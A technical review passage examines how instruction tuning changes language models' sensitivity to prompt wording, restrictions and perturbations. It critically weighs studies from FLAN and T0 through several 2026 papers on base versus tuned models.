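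Size had an inconsistent effect among the tuned models. On MMLU, the range was between 37 and 56 points for Qwen models with up to 3 billion parameters and below 8 points for larger ones. The pattern was reversed for Llama models, with ranges of about 5 points at 1 billion parameters and 4 at 3 billion, but 65 and 72 points for the two 70-billion-parameter models.

Tuning can also make a model more sensitive to changes in the prompt. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) tuned five base models on three instruction datasets of 1,000 to 150,000 examples. They measured sensitivity with POSIX, an index of how much the probability of a model's response changes when the prompt is misspelled, reworded or reformatted. Llama-3-8B tuned with the standard training method was more sensitive than its base model for all three datasets.

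The paper also notes that the standard method gave the least sensitive model in only one of 15 combinations of model and dataset. This is weak evidence against the standard method, because the researchers tried 35 settings for each combination. If all the settings were equally good, the standard one would be expected to do best in fewer than one of the 15 combinations. The comparison with the base model is better evidence.

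A difference in pretraining probably doesn't explain the Llama-3-8B result, because Chatterjee and colleagues started from the base model and controlled the tuning. Qin and colleagues compared released models, whose developers may have added preference training and made many other changes. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) makes a similar objection to comparing existing checkpoints and instead measures the same model before and after fine-tuning on a single task.

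Differences between the measures may also explain some of the conflict. POSIX uses the probability of a whole response, so a model can get a worse score without making more mistakes. If tuning makes a model more confident in its preferred response, rewording the prompt could sharply lower that response's probability but still leave it the most likely one. That would worsen the model's score on POSIX but not on a test of consistency. The POSIX prompts also came from one of the three tuning datasets, though this can't explain why Llama-3-8B got worse on the other two.

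### Wordings from the instruction data

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, tested whether tuned models do better with the instructions they saw in tuning than with new ones. They recruited 36 NLP graduate students to write instructions for 75 tasks: the 57 in MMLU and 18 from BIG-bench Lite, a varied subset of the large collaborative benchmark BIG-bench. They compared these new instructions with suitable ones from each model's tuning data. They dropped four tasks containing symbols, such as emojis, that some of the models could not read, which left 71.

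| Model | Wordings from tuning | New wordings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | 57.3% | 54.2% | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 61.4% | 59.2% | 2.2 |
| T0++ 11B | 52.6% | 49.8% | 2.8 |
| Alpaca 7B | 44.1% | 38.5% | 5.6 |
| Alpaca 13B | 49.1% | 43.9% | 5.2 |

The paper's text puts the average loss at more than five points, but these figures average 3.8. Results also varied more among the new wordings. For the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, the standard deviation rose from 2.1 to 5.2 points.

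Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, and the performance gap between familiar and new wordings did not narrow with size. They note that the result might be different for models with 175 billion parameters or more.

The losses varied by task. Alpaca lost 14 to 16 points on classification tasks with several labels, which accounts for most of its overall loss. On MMLU, none of the models lost more than 2.2 points, and T0++ gained slightly. The students had written general question-answering instructions for MMLU, and these produced internal representations close to those of the familiar instructions. For BIG-bench Lite, they wrote instructions specific to each task, while the instructions from the tuning data were generic. The new instructions were therefore more specific as well as unfamiliar, and the added specificity could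 explain some of the loss.

The experiment also included no base models, so it can't show that tuning made anything worse. For example, a base model might score 40% with both familiar and new instructions, while its tuned version scores 60% with familiar ones and 55% with new ones. The tuned model would depend on familiar wording, unlike the base model, but would still score higher with either set. A study can therefore find that tuned models depend on trained wording without contradicting the studies in which tuning improved accuracy or consistency.

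Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, tried to vary how familiar the task was while keeping the test items the same. They gave models sentences that mention two people or organizations and asked how the two are related. One version posed this as a multiple-choice question, a format common in instruction data, and the other as relation extraction, a task the models had not seen in tuning. They tested each version with several paraphrases of the instruction.

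On all four datasets, Flan-T5 11B's scores varied more across paraphrased prompts for relation extraction, the unfamiliar task, than for the multiple-choice version. The standard deviation was 2.4 to 3.8 points for relation extraction and 0.1 to 1.3 for multiple choice. This fits Sun and colleagues' findings, but a handful of paraphrases gives only a rough estimate of the variation. Relation extraction may also be harder to explain in a prompt, whether or not the model is instruction-tuned.

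### Superfluous words from FLAN's templates

Models may come to depend on single words as well as on whole instructions. In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) added a phrase that should make no difference, such as "without generating unrelated text", to FLAN's templates. They then replaced "unrelated" with synonyms and "text" with nouns typical of FLAN's instructions, such as "questions" and "summaries". To find these nouns, they looked for words that were frequent in the templates for particular tasks but not spread evenly across all of them. For comparison, they also tried nouns that scored low on this measure.

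They tested three models tuned on FLAN's collection: the 3- and 11-billion-parameter versions of Flan-T5, and the 20-billion-parameter Flan-UL2. Without the added phrase, Flan-UL2 scored 53.1% on MMLU and 34.5% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen for their difficulty. The table gives the change in points for some of the nouns.

| Noun in the added phrase | Typical of FLAN's templates | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
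|---|---|---|---|
| answers | yes | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| summaries | yes | −3.7 | −17.8 |
| sentences | yes | −21.5 | −21.9 |
| questions | yes | −35.1 | −26.6 |
| messages | no | −0.6 | −5.8 |
| terms | no | −14.8 | −15.0 |

With "questions", Flan-UL2's accuracy on MMLU fell to 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model probably often wrote something other than an option letter, which the exact-match scoring counted as an error. That would fit the researchers' explanation that the model associates these words with other tasks and their answer formats.

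A clearer example comes from a task that asks whether sentences about sports are plausible, where the right answer is "yes" or "no". The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 often replied with an option number such as "(II)". One of FLAN's training tasks uses the word "plausible" in multiple-choice questions. Adding the superfluous phrase made the model answer "yes" or "no" more often and raised its score, so breaking the association between "plausible" and multiple-choice answers can help.

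The evidence for an effect of particular words is strong only for Flan-UL2, which lost an average of 16.1 points on MMLU with the typical nouns and 4.4 with the others. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 lost 5.6 and 4.9 points, so most of its loss came from adding any such phrase. Suzuki and colleagues also observe that the larger models lost more. But this is weak evidence that scale makes the problem worse, because only the two Flan-T5 models share a design, and UL2's pretraining differed from T5's. Like Sun and colleagues, they did not test base models for comparison.

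### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

A model could also be insensitive to wording because it ignores what the instruction means. Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested this on NLI in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* They reasoned that a person who understands instructions should do better with a good one than with a misleading one or irrelevant text. Some of their templates described NLI correctly. Others put an unrelated sentence between the premise and the hypothesis, asked whether one sentence paraphrased the other, or gave a different task, such as judging whether the sentiment was positive.

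They trained models with each kind of template on small numbers of examples. Irrelevant templates and the mildly misleading paraphrase question worked as well as correct templates, regardless of the number of examples. Only templates that named an entirely different task did significantly worse, and only with 8 to 128 examples. These models would look robust on a test that measures how much scores vary between correct and irrelevant instructions, because they could learn the task from the examples without using the instruction.

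Sun and colleagues point out that this earlier work didn't focus on instruction-tuned models. They ran a related test on the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, using seven BIG-bench datasets and no solved examples. The instruction did matter, but its familiarity seemed to matter more than its meaning. On average, the model scored higher with instructions from its tuning data that described the wrong task than with correct instructions it had not seen.

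Sun and colleagues chose the wrong instructions from tasks with the same form of output as the task being tested, so a classification task got an instruction for another classification task. A familiar instruction may therefore help Flan-T5 mainly by indicating the form of the answer, even when it names the wrong task.

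## Tests that perturb reasoning problems or restrict the output

Three studies from 2026 compared base and tuned models on answers they had to write out, and the results conflict. In the first, base models beat tuned ones at arithmetic. In the second, tuned models gave much less thorough answers when the prompt banned commas, while base models changed little. In the third, tuned models coped far better than base models when the researchers blocked the models' preferred words. All three studies used models released by developers, most of which had also been through preference training, so none isolates the effect of instruction tuning.

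### Base models ahead at arithmetic

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) tested eight pairs of models with 600 million to a trillion parameters. Its main test was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems. Each model had 20 attempts at each problem, and the problem counted as solved if at least one answer was right (Pass@20).

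| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5% | 84.8% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 86.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 90.1% |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7% | 61.9% | 73.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.7% | 67.9% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
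| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.6% | 69.9% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

Without solved examples, the base model scored higher than its instruction-tuned counterpart in seven of the eight pairs, by as much as 32.67 points for Llama 3 70B. With eight examples, the base model scored higher in four pairs and the tuned model in the other four. Munjal and colleagues infer that tuned models rely more on particular prompting patterns than on reasoning.

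The tuned models' zero-shot scores are strange, though. The smallest Qwen3 scored 17 points higher than Kimi K2, a model more than a thousand times larger. DeepSeek V3.1 solved only 70% of the grade-school problems, but about 90% or more of the much harder problems in Math-500. These models can do the arithmetic, so something else about the test probably lowered their scores.

### Prompts, sampling and answer extraction

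Munjal and colleagues tested base and tuned models differently. For base models, they took the 20 most likely first tokens, let the model continue from each, and used a small language model to extract the answers. They prompted tuned models to put their reasoning and answer in JSON, a structured data format, and sampled 20 times at a temperature of 0.05. A model writes nearly the same thing every time at that setting, so tuned models got little more than one distinct attempt, compared with 20 for base models.

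That matters a lot under Pass@20. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{20},$$

which is already 90% when $p$ is 0.11. Real attempts are not independent, so this exaggerates the benefit. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try the same sampling method on tuned models.

However, sampling can't explain why the tuned Qwen3 8B scored only 67.9%. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, got 93.2% from Qwen3 8B with a single attempt per problem, and 94.3% from Qwen3 14B.

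The request for JSON is the most likely cause of the loss in accuracy. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, used a very similar prompt without examples, and Qwen3 8B scored 56.7% on GSM8K. Only 62.6% of its outputs were valid JSON. They then kept the prompt but blocked any token that would break the format or make the answer something other than a whole number. Accuracy rose to 90.9%. For Llama 3 8B, it rose from 42.1% to 71.8%. Most of the loss therefore came from formatting rather than arithmetic.

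Other evidence is less clear. Munjal and colleagues repaired malformed JSON, which should have recovered some answers. In Verma's tests of three tuned models, the effect of asking for JSON ranged from a 5.7-point gain in accuracy to a 3.4-point loss. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that Qwen3 8B lost 9 points on Math-500 when asked for JSON, even though the scoring also accepted answers from outputs that weren't valid JSON. Recent closed models lost little or nothing. So asking for JSON can lower a model's score by anywhere from nothing to more than 30 points, depending on the model and the scoring. The JSON requirement is a good but unproven explanation for the GSM8K result.

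The choice of answer extraction rule can have an effect of the same size. Verma scored the same set of Qwen3 8B's GSM8K answers with three plausible extraction rules and got 54.6%, 87.9% and 90.4%.

Another possible cause is the chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from a tuned model's reply. Munjal and colleagues do not say whether they used one. Verma found that Qwen3 14B scored 77.2% on the multiple-choice test MMLU when it wrote its answer after a chat template. It scored 21.1%, below chance, when it was scored from the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position after the template. The corresponding gap was 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for Mistral 7B, so a setup that works for one model family can give badly wrong scores for another.

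The benefit of eight solved examples fits this explanation too, since they show a model how to lay out its answer as well as how to reason.

### Medical calculations and perturbed problems

Munjal and colleagues' other tests are also weak evidence against tuning. On Math-500, when Qwen3 was scored with the more lenient of its two graders, tuned models beat their base models in five pairs, tied in one, and trailed by less than a point in two. With the stricter grader, the Qwen3 14B base model's lead was 10.8 points instead of 0.8.

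On MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, base models led in six of the eight pairs when the prompt contained no examples. But 20 varied guesses help a lot when few answers are plausible. The smallest Qwen3 base model scored 93% on diagnosis questions, whose answers are mostly small whole numbers, and 5% on questions about dates. The published figures also seem to contain errors. The SmolLM3 and Llama 3 3B base models have identical scores in six of seven categories, and one row for the smallest Qwen3 model is identical to a row for the 8-billion-parameter model.

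Math-Perturb Hard, the test in the study closest to a challenge set, alters Math-500 problems so that the familiar solution method no longer works. Kimi K2 fell from 94.2% to 76.3% and Llama 3 70B from 59.8% to 22.2%. Qwen3 14B fell by 38 points according to one grader and 16 according to the other. All three models are tuned, and the paper gives no base-model scores on the altered problems. The drops could come from tuning, from pretraining, or just from the altered problems being harder.

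### Answers without commas

In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked models 40 questions, such as "Explain gradient descent in simple terms." They then repeated each question with an added restriction. The eight restrictions included bans on commas, bullet points, and the word "the".

A judge model saw the free and restricted answers side by side, in random order, and rated how comprehensive each was from 1 to 10. The measure is the relative change in the average rating,

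$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{c}_{\text{restricted}} - \bar{c}_{\text{free}}}{\bar{c}_{\text{free}}}.$$

GPT-4o's average rating of Llama 3.1 8B fell 31%, from 8.95 to 6.17, when the prompt banned commas. Over all eight restrictions, the seven tuned models lost between 17% (Mistral 7B) and 48% (Qwen2.5 7B). The paper's lower figure of 14% comes from a different judge's ratings of Mistral. Llama 3.3 70B lost 35% and Llama 3.1 8B lost 26%, so size did not help in that comparison.

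Ten people with scientific training also compared answers from three tuned models. They weren't told which answers were restricted, though an essay without "the" is easy to spot. They rated the restricted answers less comprehensive, by 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 47% for Qwen, close to the judges' figures. Ratings for content, such as coverage and correctness, fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as those for concision and readability, so the restricted answers did contain less.

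When a judge rated Llama's answers one at a time, the measured drop in quality from the restrictions was only 3.5%, compared with 23.4% when the same judge saw the restricted and unrestricted answers together. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that scoring answers one at a time misses losses in quality. It could also mean that readers find a shorter answer adequate unless they see a longer one.

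As another check, GPT-4o listed the factual claims in free answers to eight of the questions and looked for them in the restricted answers. On average, it found 49.8% of them. Two free answers to the same question would also differ, but the study does not report by how much. When bullet points were banned, Mistral's answers were slightly longer than before and GPT-4o rated them nearly as comprehensive, yet they contained only 59% of the original claims. Much of the apparent loss may therefore be ordinary variation between answers.

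### The base models' starting point

Base models seemed much less affected. Across all the restrictions, Llama's base model lost 8% and Mistral's 11%, while Qwen's gained 7%. But GPT-4o's ratings show how much lower they started:

| Pair | Base, free | Base, restricted | Tuned, free | Tuned, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.36 | 5.88 | 8.89 | 6.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.82 | 6.23 | 8.97 | 4.66 |
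| Mistral 7B | 6.01 | 5.33 | 8.28 | 6.84 |

Even with a restriction, the tuned Llama and Mistral models got higher ratings than their unrestricted base models. Only Qwen was rated below its base model. These comparisons are rough because the judge never saw base and tuned answers together. So in Llama and Mistral, tuning added a lot of detail and the restrictions removed much of it.

It is also unclear whether the base models followed the restrictions. The tuned Llama and Qwen models did so about 95% of the time, but the paper gives no such figures for base models, and a model that ignores a ban on commas would not be expected to change its answer. Under the ban on "the", the Llama and Mistral base models lost 23% and 24%, about as much as the tuned versions. "No systematic loss" is a fair description of Qwen's base model but less so of Mistral's, which did worse under seven of the eight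 restrictions.

### What the probes show

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that tuned models can write full answers under these restrictions but plan short ones. Their best evidence comes from having each model answer freely and then rewrite its answer to obey the ban. Llama's answers kept 96% of their original length this way, compared with 49% when the ban applied from the start. The share rose from 52% to 91% for Mistral and from 13% to 59% for Qwen.

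They also trained probes, simple linear models that predict the length of an answer from the network's internal state just before it starts writing. The usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the actual length, $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted length and $\bar{y}$ the average. Perfect prediction gives 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. The best probes scored 0.51 to 0.94 on five tuned models and below zero on two base models. The scores were highest for the models that lost the most detail.

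This is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. Two-thirds of the prompts contained a ban, and bans made answers shorter, so a probe could predict length fairly well just by detecting the ban. If a ban shortens answers by $d$ on average and lengths otherwise vary with standard deviation $s$, detecting it gives

$$R^2 = \frac{\tfrac{2}{9}d^2}{\tfrac{2}{9}d^2 + s^2}.$$

That is 0.47 when $d = 2s$ and 0.78 when $d = 4s$. The link between probe scores and lost detail is then almost automatic. In Qwen2.5, the probe scored 0.77 at the earliest layer tested, which also suggests that its score partly reflected the prompt. The base models had only 30 samples each, against 120 for the tuned models, and a linear probe with thousands of inputs can easily fail on so few. Training the probes only on restricted prompts would be a better test.

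### Blocking the preferred word

A restriction written into the prompt tests whether a model follows instructions as well as whether it can work within the restriction. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by leaving the prompt unchanged and restricting the model during decoding. Whenever the most likely next token would start a new word, the method blocks the top $i$ candidates and makes the model use the next one. It doesn't block tokens inside words, because doing so wrecked the output.

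They measured the dose by how much less likely the replacement token $x^*$ was than the model's first choice $x^{\text{nom}}$:

$$\Delta S = \log_2 \frac{P(x^{\text{nom}})}{P(x^*)}.$$

If the first choice had a probability of 0.8 and the replacement 0.1, the dose is 3 bits. The outcome measure, conditional retention, is the share of problems a model normally solves that it still solves with blocking. All models saw two solved examples and reasoned step by step. These are the results on GSM8K with only the top candidate blocked:

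| Pair | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 48% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39% | 85% |

Tuning helped a great deal in every pair except Llama 3.1 8B, whose tuned version often fell into repetition or never reached an answer. Doubling its token limit made no difference. At 70 billion parameters, Llama did show a benefit, with 36% for the base model and 75% for the tuned one. (Those two figures are accuracy with blocking divided by normal accuracy, a slightly different measure.)

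Size helped too, though not steadily. Retention for the Qwen2.5 base models was 6% at 0.5 billion parameters, 23% at 3 billion, 8% at 7 billion and 59% at 32 billion. Tuning did not improve retention at the smallest size. At 32 billion, tuning helped most under heavy blocking. With the top eight candidates removed, the tuned model retained 74% and the base model 13%.

Outside the Llama family, the tuned models received a larger average dose than their base models because they were more certain of their first choices, so a lighter average dose doesn't explain their advantage. But this average is per blocked word, so it doesn't show how many words were blocked in each answer. The method can miss numerals and words attached to punctuation, so a model that writes more of its working as equations might face fewer blocks. Kamijo and colleagues could check this by comparing total doses.

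The advantage also depended on the task. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, base and tuned models differed little in any family. On the programming test HumanEval, nearly every score was zero, because code has no synonyms for words such as "return".

### Why the results conflict

The three studies disturb different things and reward different things.

| Study | What changes | What counts as success | Base model's starting level |
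|---|---|---|---|
| Munjal and colleagues | Solved examples, the subject, or the problem itself | One right answer in 20 attempts | Not comparable, because prompts and sampling differ |
| Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues | An instruction to avoid a word or punctuation mark | An answer as comprehensive as before | About 6 out of 10, against 8 to 9 for tuned models |
| Kamijo and colleagues | The words available during writing | A right answer to a problem solved before | Adjusted for, since only solved problems count |

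The third comparison is the fairest. Its measure accounts for different starting levels, and a base model that solves fewer problems probably solves the easier ones, which should work in its favor. The GSM8K result from the first study is the least convincing, and I would not use it as evidence that tuning harms reasoning.

The results of the other two studies conflict most for Qwen2.5 7B, which appears in both. In the two-pass experiment, tuning made the model much more fragile when the prompt banned commas or "the", and the tuned model's answers shrank to 13% of their usual length. Tuning made it much less fragile when Kamijo and colleagues blocked its preferred words without telling it. The tuned model's answers then grew to about 1.6 times their usual length as it worked around the blocked words.

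One explanation is that tuned models treat a restriction in the prompt as a sign that the user wants a plainer or shorter answer. Blocking a word gives no such sign, so the model continues the task. One study also used mostly open-ended explanations, while the other used arithmetic. But this difference can't fully explain Qwen's results, because Qwen also lost 51% of its comprehensiveness on the math questions of a standard chat benchmark when the restrictions were written in the prompt.

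### Relevance to classification challenge sets

Little of this applies directly to HANS, ANLI or PAWS, because their answers are one-word labels such as "entailment", which can't become less comprehensive and don't require a long plan.

Blocking words doesn't work on labels either. If the model's first choice on a HANS item is "True", blocking it may just produce "False". Kamijo and colleagues had this problem on MMLU, where their method often blocked the answer letter itself. Nguyen and colleagues used a milder restriction on film reviews. Their prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative", but the four tuned models could answer only with substitutes such as "Good" or "Disappointing". Accuracy fell from 81.6–94.6% to 76.0–85.8%. The models could mostly express the same judgment in other words, but without results for the base versions, we can't tell whether tuning helped.

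The problems with answer extraction are more relevant, because they can affect any classification study that reads labels from generated text.

The blocking method might be useful on challenge sets if the model wrote out its reasoning first and the researchers did not block its final label. The GSM8K results suggest that tuned models would hold up better when they reason first, but the TriviaQA results give little reason to expect an advantage when they answer directly.

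## Experiments that vary the instruction data

Released base and tuned models usually differ in several ways at once. To find out which part of the instruction data matters, researchers can train several copies of one model and change a single thing between them. These experiments, which come closest to showing cause, show that training on more tasks raises accuracy on new tasks and that some changes to the training make a model a little less sensitive to wording, but few of the experiments included a challenge set.

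### More tasks

Wei and colleagues tuned the FLAN base model on between one and seven clusters of tasks. They held out NLI, commonsense reasoning and factual questions, and again left paraphrase data out of the tuning. Average accuracy on the held-out tasks rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, which made almost no difference, and it was still rising at seven clusters. They added the clusters in a fixed order, from most tasks to fewest, so we can't tell from the experiment which cluster helped which test.

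Another experiment kept all seven clusters and varied the number of datasets in each. Going from one dataset per cluster to four raised the average by almost 10%, so more data of the same general kind also helped.

In the T0 experiments, training on more datasets also improved accuracy, but it did not reliably make the model less dependent on the prompt. Webson and colleagues increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55, and the median score across prompts rose at both steps on all five of the held-out datasets they compared. The interquartile range of scores across prompts narrowed on only one of the five datasets at the first step and two at the second.

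### More wordings

Webson and colleagues kept the datasets fixed and varied the number of prompts written for each, to separate the effect of prompt wording from the effect of the tasks. They trained all the models for the same number of steps.

| Average prompts per dataset | Median accuracy | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 (the base model) to 1 | Often much higher | No consistent change |
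| From 1 to 5.7 | Higher on 8 of 11 datasets | Narrower on 7 of 11 |
| From 5.7 to 8.0 | Higher on 9 of 11 datasets | Narrower on 8 of 11 |

Webson and colleagues conclude that more prompts make a model more robust to wording. The evidence for this is thin. If extra prompts had no effect and each dataset were equally likely to go either way, the range would narrow on at least 7 of 11 datasets with probability

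$$\frac{330+165+55+11+1}{2^{11}} \approx 0.27.$$

The figure for 8 of 11 is 0.11. The 11 datasets are also not independent, because three of them are the rounds of ANLI. The last row of the table combines two changes, since it adds prompts and those prompts pose different tasks, such as writing a question to fit a given answer.

In FLAN's experiment, using four or ten templates per dataset instead of one made very little difference to accuracy, and none once there were four datasets per cluster. This surprised Wei and colleagues, who had written ten templates to keep the model from overfitting to one. Webson and colleagues suggest that their own result differed because their prompts were more varied. In one of them, for example, the user runs the website Quora and asks whether two questions can be merged. Neither team tested that explanation, and the base models also differed in size and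 design.

The number of tasks clearly affects accuracy but has no reliable effect on spread. The number of wordings may have a weak effect on spread, and its effect on accuracy is disputed.

### Tuning without instructions

The gain on new tasks might come mostly from training on many datasets rather than from the instructions. To test this, Wei and colleagues tuned one model on bare inputs and outputs, and another on inputs labeled only with the name of the task and dataset, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]". The NLI column below averages RTE, CommitmentBank and the three rounds of ANLI. The last column also covers reading comprehension, factual questions and translation.

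| Tuning prompts | Test prompts | NLI | Average of four task types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (FLAN) | Instructions | 56.2 | 55.2 |
| None | Instructions | 50.5 | 37.3 |
| Dataset names | Instructions | 52.8 | 46.6 |
| Dataset names | Dataset names | 60.2 | 47.0 |

On average, instructions mattered a great deal, and Wei and colleagues call them crucial. NLI is different. The model tuned and tested with dataset names scored higher than FLAN, which they attribute largely to CommitmentBank, a test with only 56 items, where it scored 83.9% and FLAN averaged 64.1%. Removing that test leaves ANLI and RTE:

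$$\frac{5 \times 60.2 - 83.9}{4} \approx 54.3, \qquad \frac{5 \times 56.2 - 64.1}{4} \approx 54.2.$$

The base model averaged 48.0% on the same four tests, so tuning added about 6 points whether the training prompts contained instructions or only dataset names. Three of the four tests are from ANLI, so most or all of FLAN's zero-shot gain on ANLI could come from training on many tasks. The comparison is imperfect because FLAN's scores average several templates, the base model used GPT-3's prompts, and a dataset's name may itself give a model some information about the task. But it is the most direct evidence for any challenge set on whether the instructions themselves caused the gain, and it gives no sign that they did.

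### A penalty for answering paraphrases differently

Other researchers tried to reduce sensitivity to wording directly. After finding that tuned models do worse with unfamiliar instructions, Sun and colleagues added a term to the training objective that penalizes a model for changing its answer when the instruction is reworded:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \sum_j D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\hat{y}_r^{(j)}, \hat{y}_i^{(j)}\right).$$

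The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the right answer. In the second, $\hat{y}_r^{(j)}$ and $\hat{y}_i^{(j)}$ are the model's probabilities for the $j$th token of the answer, given the original instruction $r$ and a paraphrase $i$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The researchers set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.8 and had GPT-4 write the paraphrases, using about 1,000 examples from each model's instruction data.

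The researchers trained only a soft prompt, a set of learned vectors placed before the input, and left the model's own weights unchanged. The table shows accuracy with new instructions.

| Model and test | Before | Soft prompt only | Soft prompt and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B, MMLU | 47.5% | 47.6% | 47.9% |
| Flan-T5 3B, BIG-bench Lite | 51.9% | 52.1% | 53.7% |
| Alpaca 7B, MMLU | 39.7% | 40.0% | 41.8% |
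| Alpaca 7B, BIG-bench Lite | 42.9% | 43.0% | 46.6% |

The middle column shows almost no gain from using the same paraphrases without the penalty, so the improvement came from the penalty. On BIG-bench Lite, the penalty cut Alpaca's deficit with new instructions from 4.7 points to 1.3 and Flan-T5's from 4.2 to 2.2. Training all of the weights instead made Flan-T5 much worse, with or without the penalty, perhaps because the model overfitted such a small dataset.

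Most of Flan-T5's improvement came from yes-or-no classification, where accuracy rose by 4.2 points. The other kinds of task gained less than half a point each. Sun and colleagues explain the gains by showing that the model's internal representations of new and familiar instructions moved closer together for three of the four kinds of task. For question answering on BIG-bench Lite, the representations moved slightly apart, but accuracy still rose by 0.4 points.

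### Contrastive instruction tuning

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, worked on the internal representations directly. Their method, CoIN, compares three kinds of example. The first is an ordinary training example. The second has the same item and answer with a reworded instruction, and the third has the same instruction with a different item and a different answer. If $h$, $h^+$ and $h_j^-$ are the model's internal states for the three, the added loss is

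$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \frac{e^{s(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(h,h^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s(h,h_j^-)/\tau}},$$

where $s$ measures similarity and $\tau$, set to 0.05, controls how sharply the loss responds to it. The loss falls as $h$ moves toward the reworded version and away from the items with other answers. The researchers first tried examples from unrelated tasks as the negative cases, but the model already told those apart so easily that it learned little.

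They trained Alpaca further on about 52,000 examples from FLAN's collection, once with the contrastive loss and once without. They then tested both versions on ten datasets from GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, using instructions that neither version had seen. Some instructions were clean, while others contained misspellings, substituted words or a string of random characters, or were fully paraphrased.

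CoIN was more accurate in all five conditions. Its lead was 1.9 points on clean instructions, 1.5 on paraphrases and 4.4 on substituted words, which had hurt the other version most. The average lead in these results is 2.9 points, though the paper's abstract gives 2.5. The researchers chose the strength of the contrastive loss by looking at the same tests, so the gains may be slightly optimistic. Results by type of task are more informative:

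| Task | Accuracy without CoIN | Accuracy with CoIN | Standard deviation, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 89.0% | 90.4% | 4.1, 3.1 |
| NLI | 64.4% | 66.1% | 3.7, 3.5 |
| Paraphrase | 63.0% | 68.5% | 11.0, 5.9 |
| Grammar | 62.0% | 68.4% | 9.2, 3.9 |

Variation fell by about half on paraphrase and grammar tasks but barely changed on NLI. Yan and colleagues suggest that the relation between two sentences in NLI is too complex for the representations to capture fully.

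All ten test datasets also come from tasks the model was trained on. This choice was deliberate, so that failures could be attributed to the instruction rather than to an unfamiliar task. The experiment therefore shows robustness to new wordings of familiar tasks, but it does not test new tasks.

### Deliberately noisy instructions

Damaging the training instructions takes fewer resources. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (October 2025) tuned four base models on about 123,000 examples. They deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions and left the rest of each example unchanged. They also tested the untuned base models, which most studies of these remedies leave out.

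The table gives accuracy when every test instruction was damaged in the same ways. BBH is BIG-Bench Hard.

| Model | MMLU: base | MMLU: clean tuning | MMLU: noisy tuning | BBH: base | BBH: clean tuning | BBH: noisy tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 54.9 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.8 | 60.7 | 61.2 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.5 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.8 |
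| Qwen2.5 72B | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.6 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 |

In five of the eight comparisons, noisy tuning beat clean tuning by 0.7 points or less, and in another the two tied. Model size affected scores much more than noise did on both tests.

The clearest exception is the smaller Qwen model on BBH. With undamaged instructions, its base and clean-tuned versions scored about the same (66.7% and 66.8%). When all the instructions were damaged, the base model lost 11.8 points, the clean-tuned version lost 16.2, and a version tuned on half-damaged instructions lost 12.2. Here, ordinary instruction tuning made the model more dependent on well-formed instructions, and noise in the training data removed nearly all of the added dependence. Differences in pretraining can't explain this, because all three versions share the same pretraining. By contrast, clean tuning slightly reduced the larger Qwen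 model's losses.

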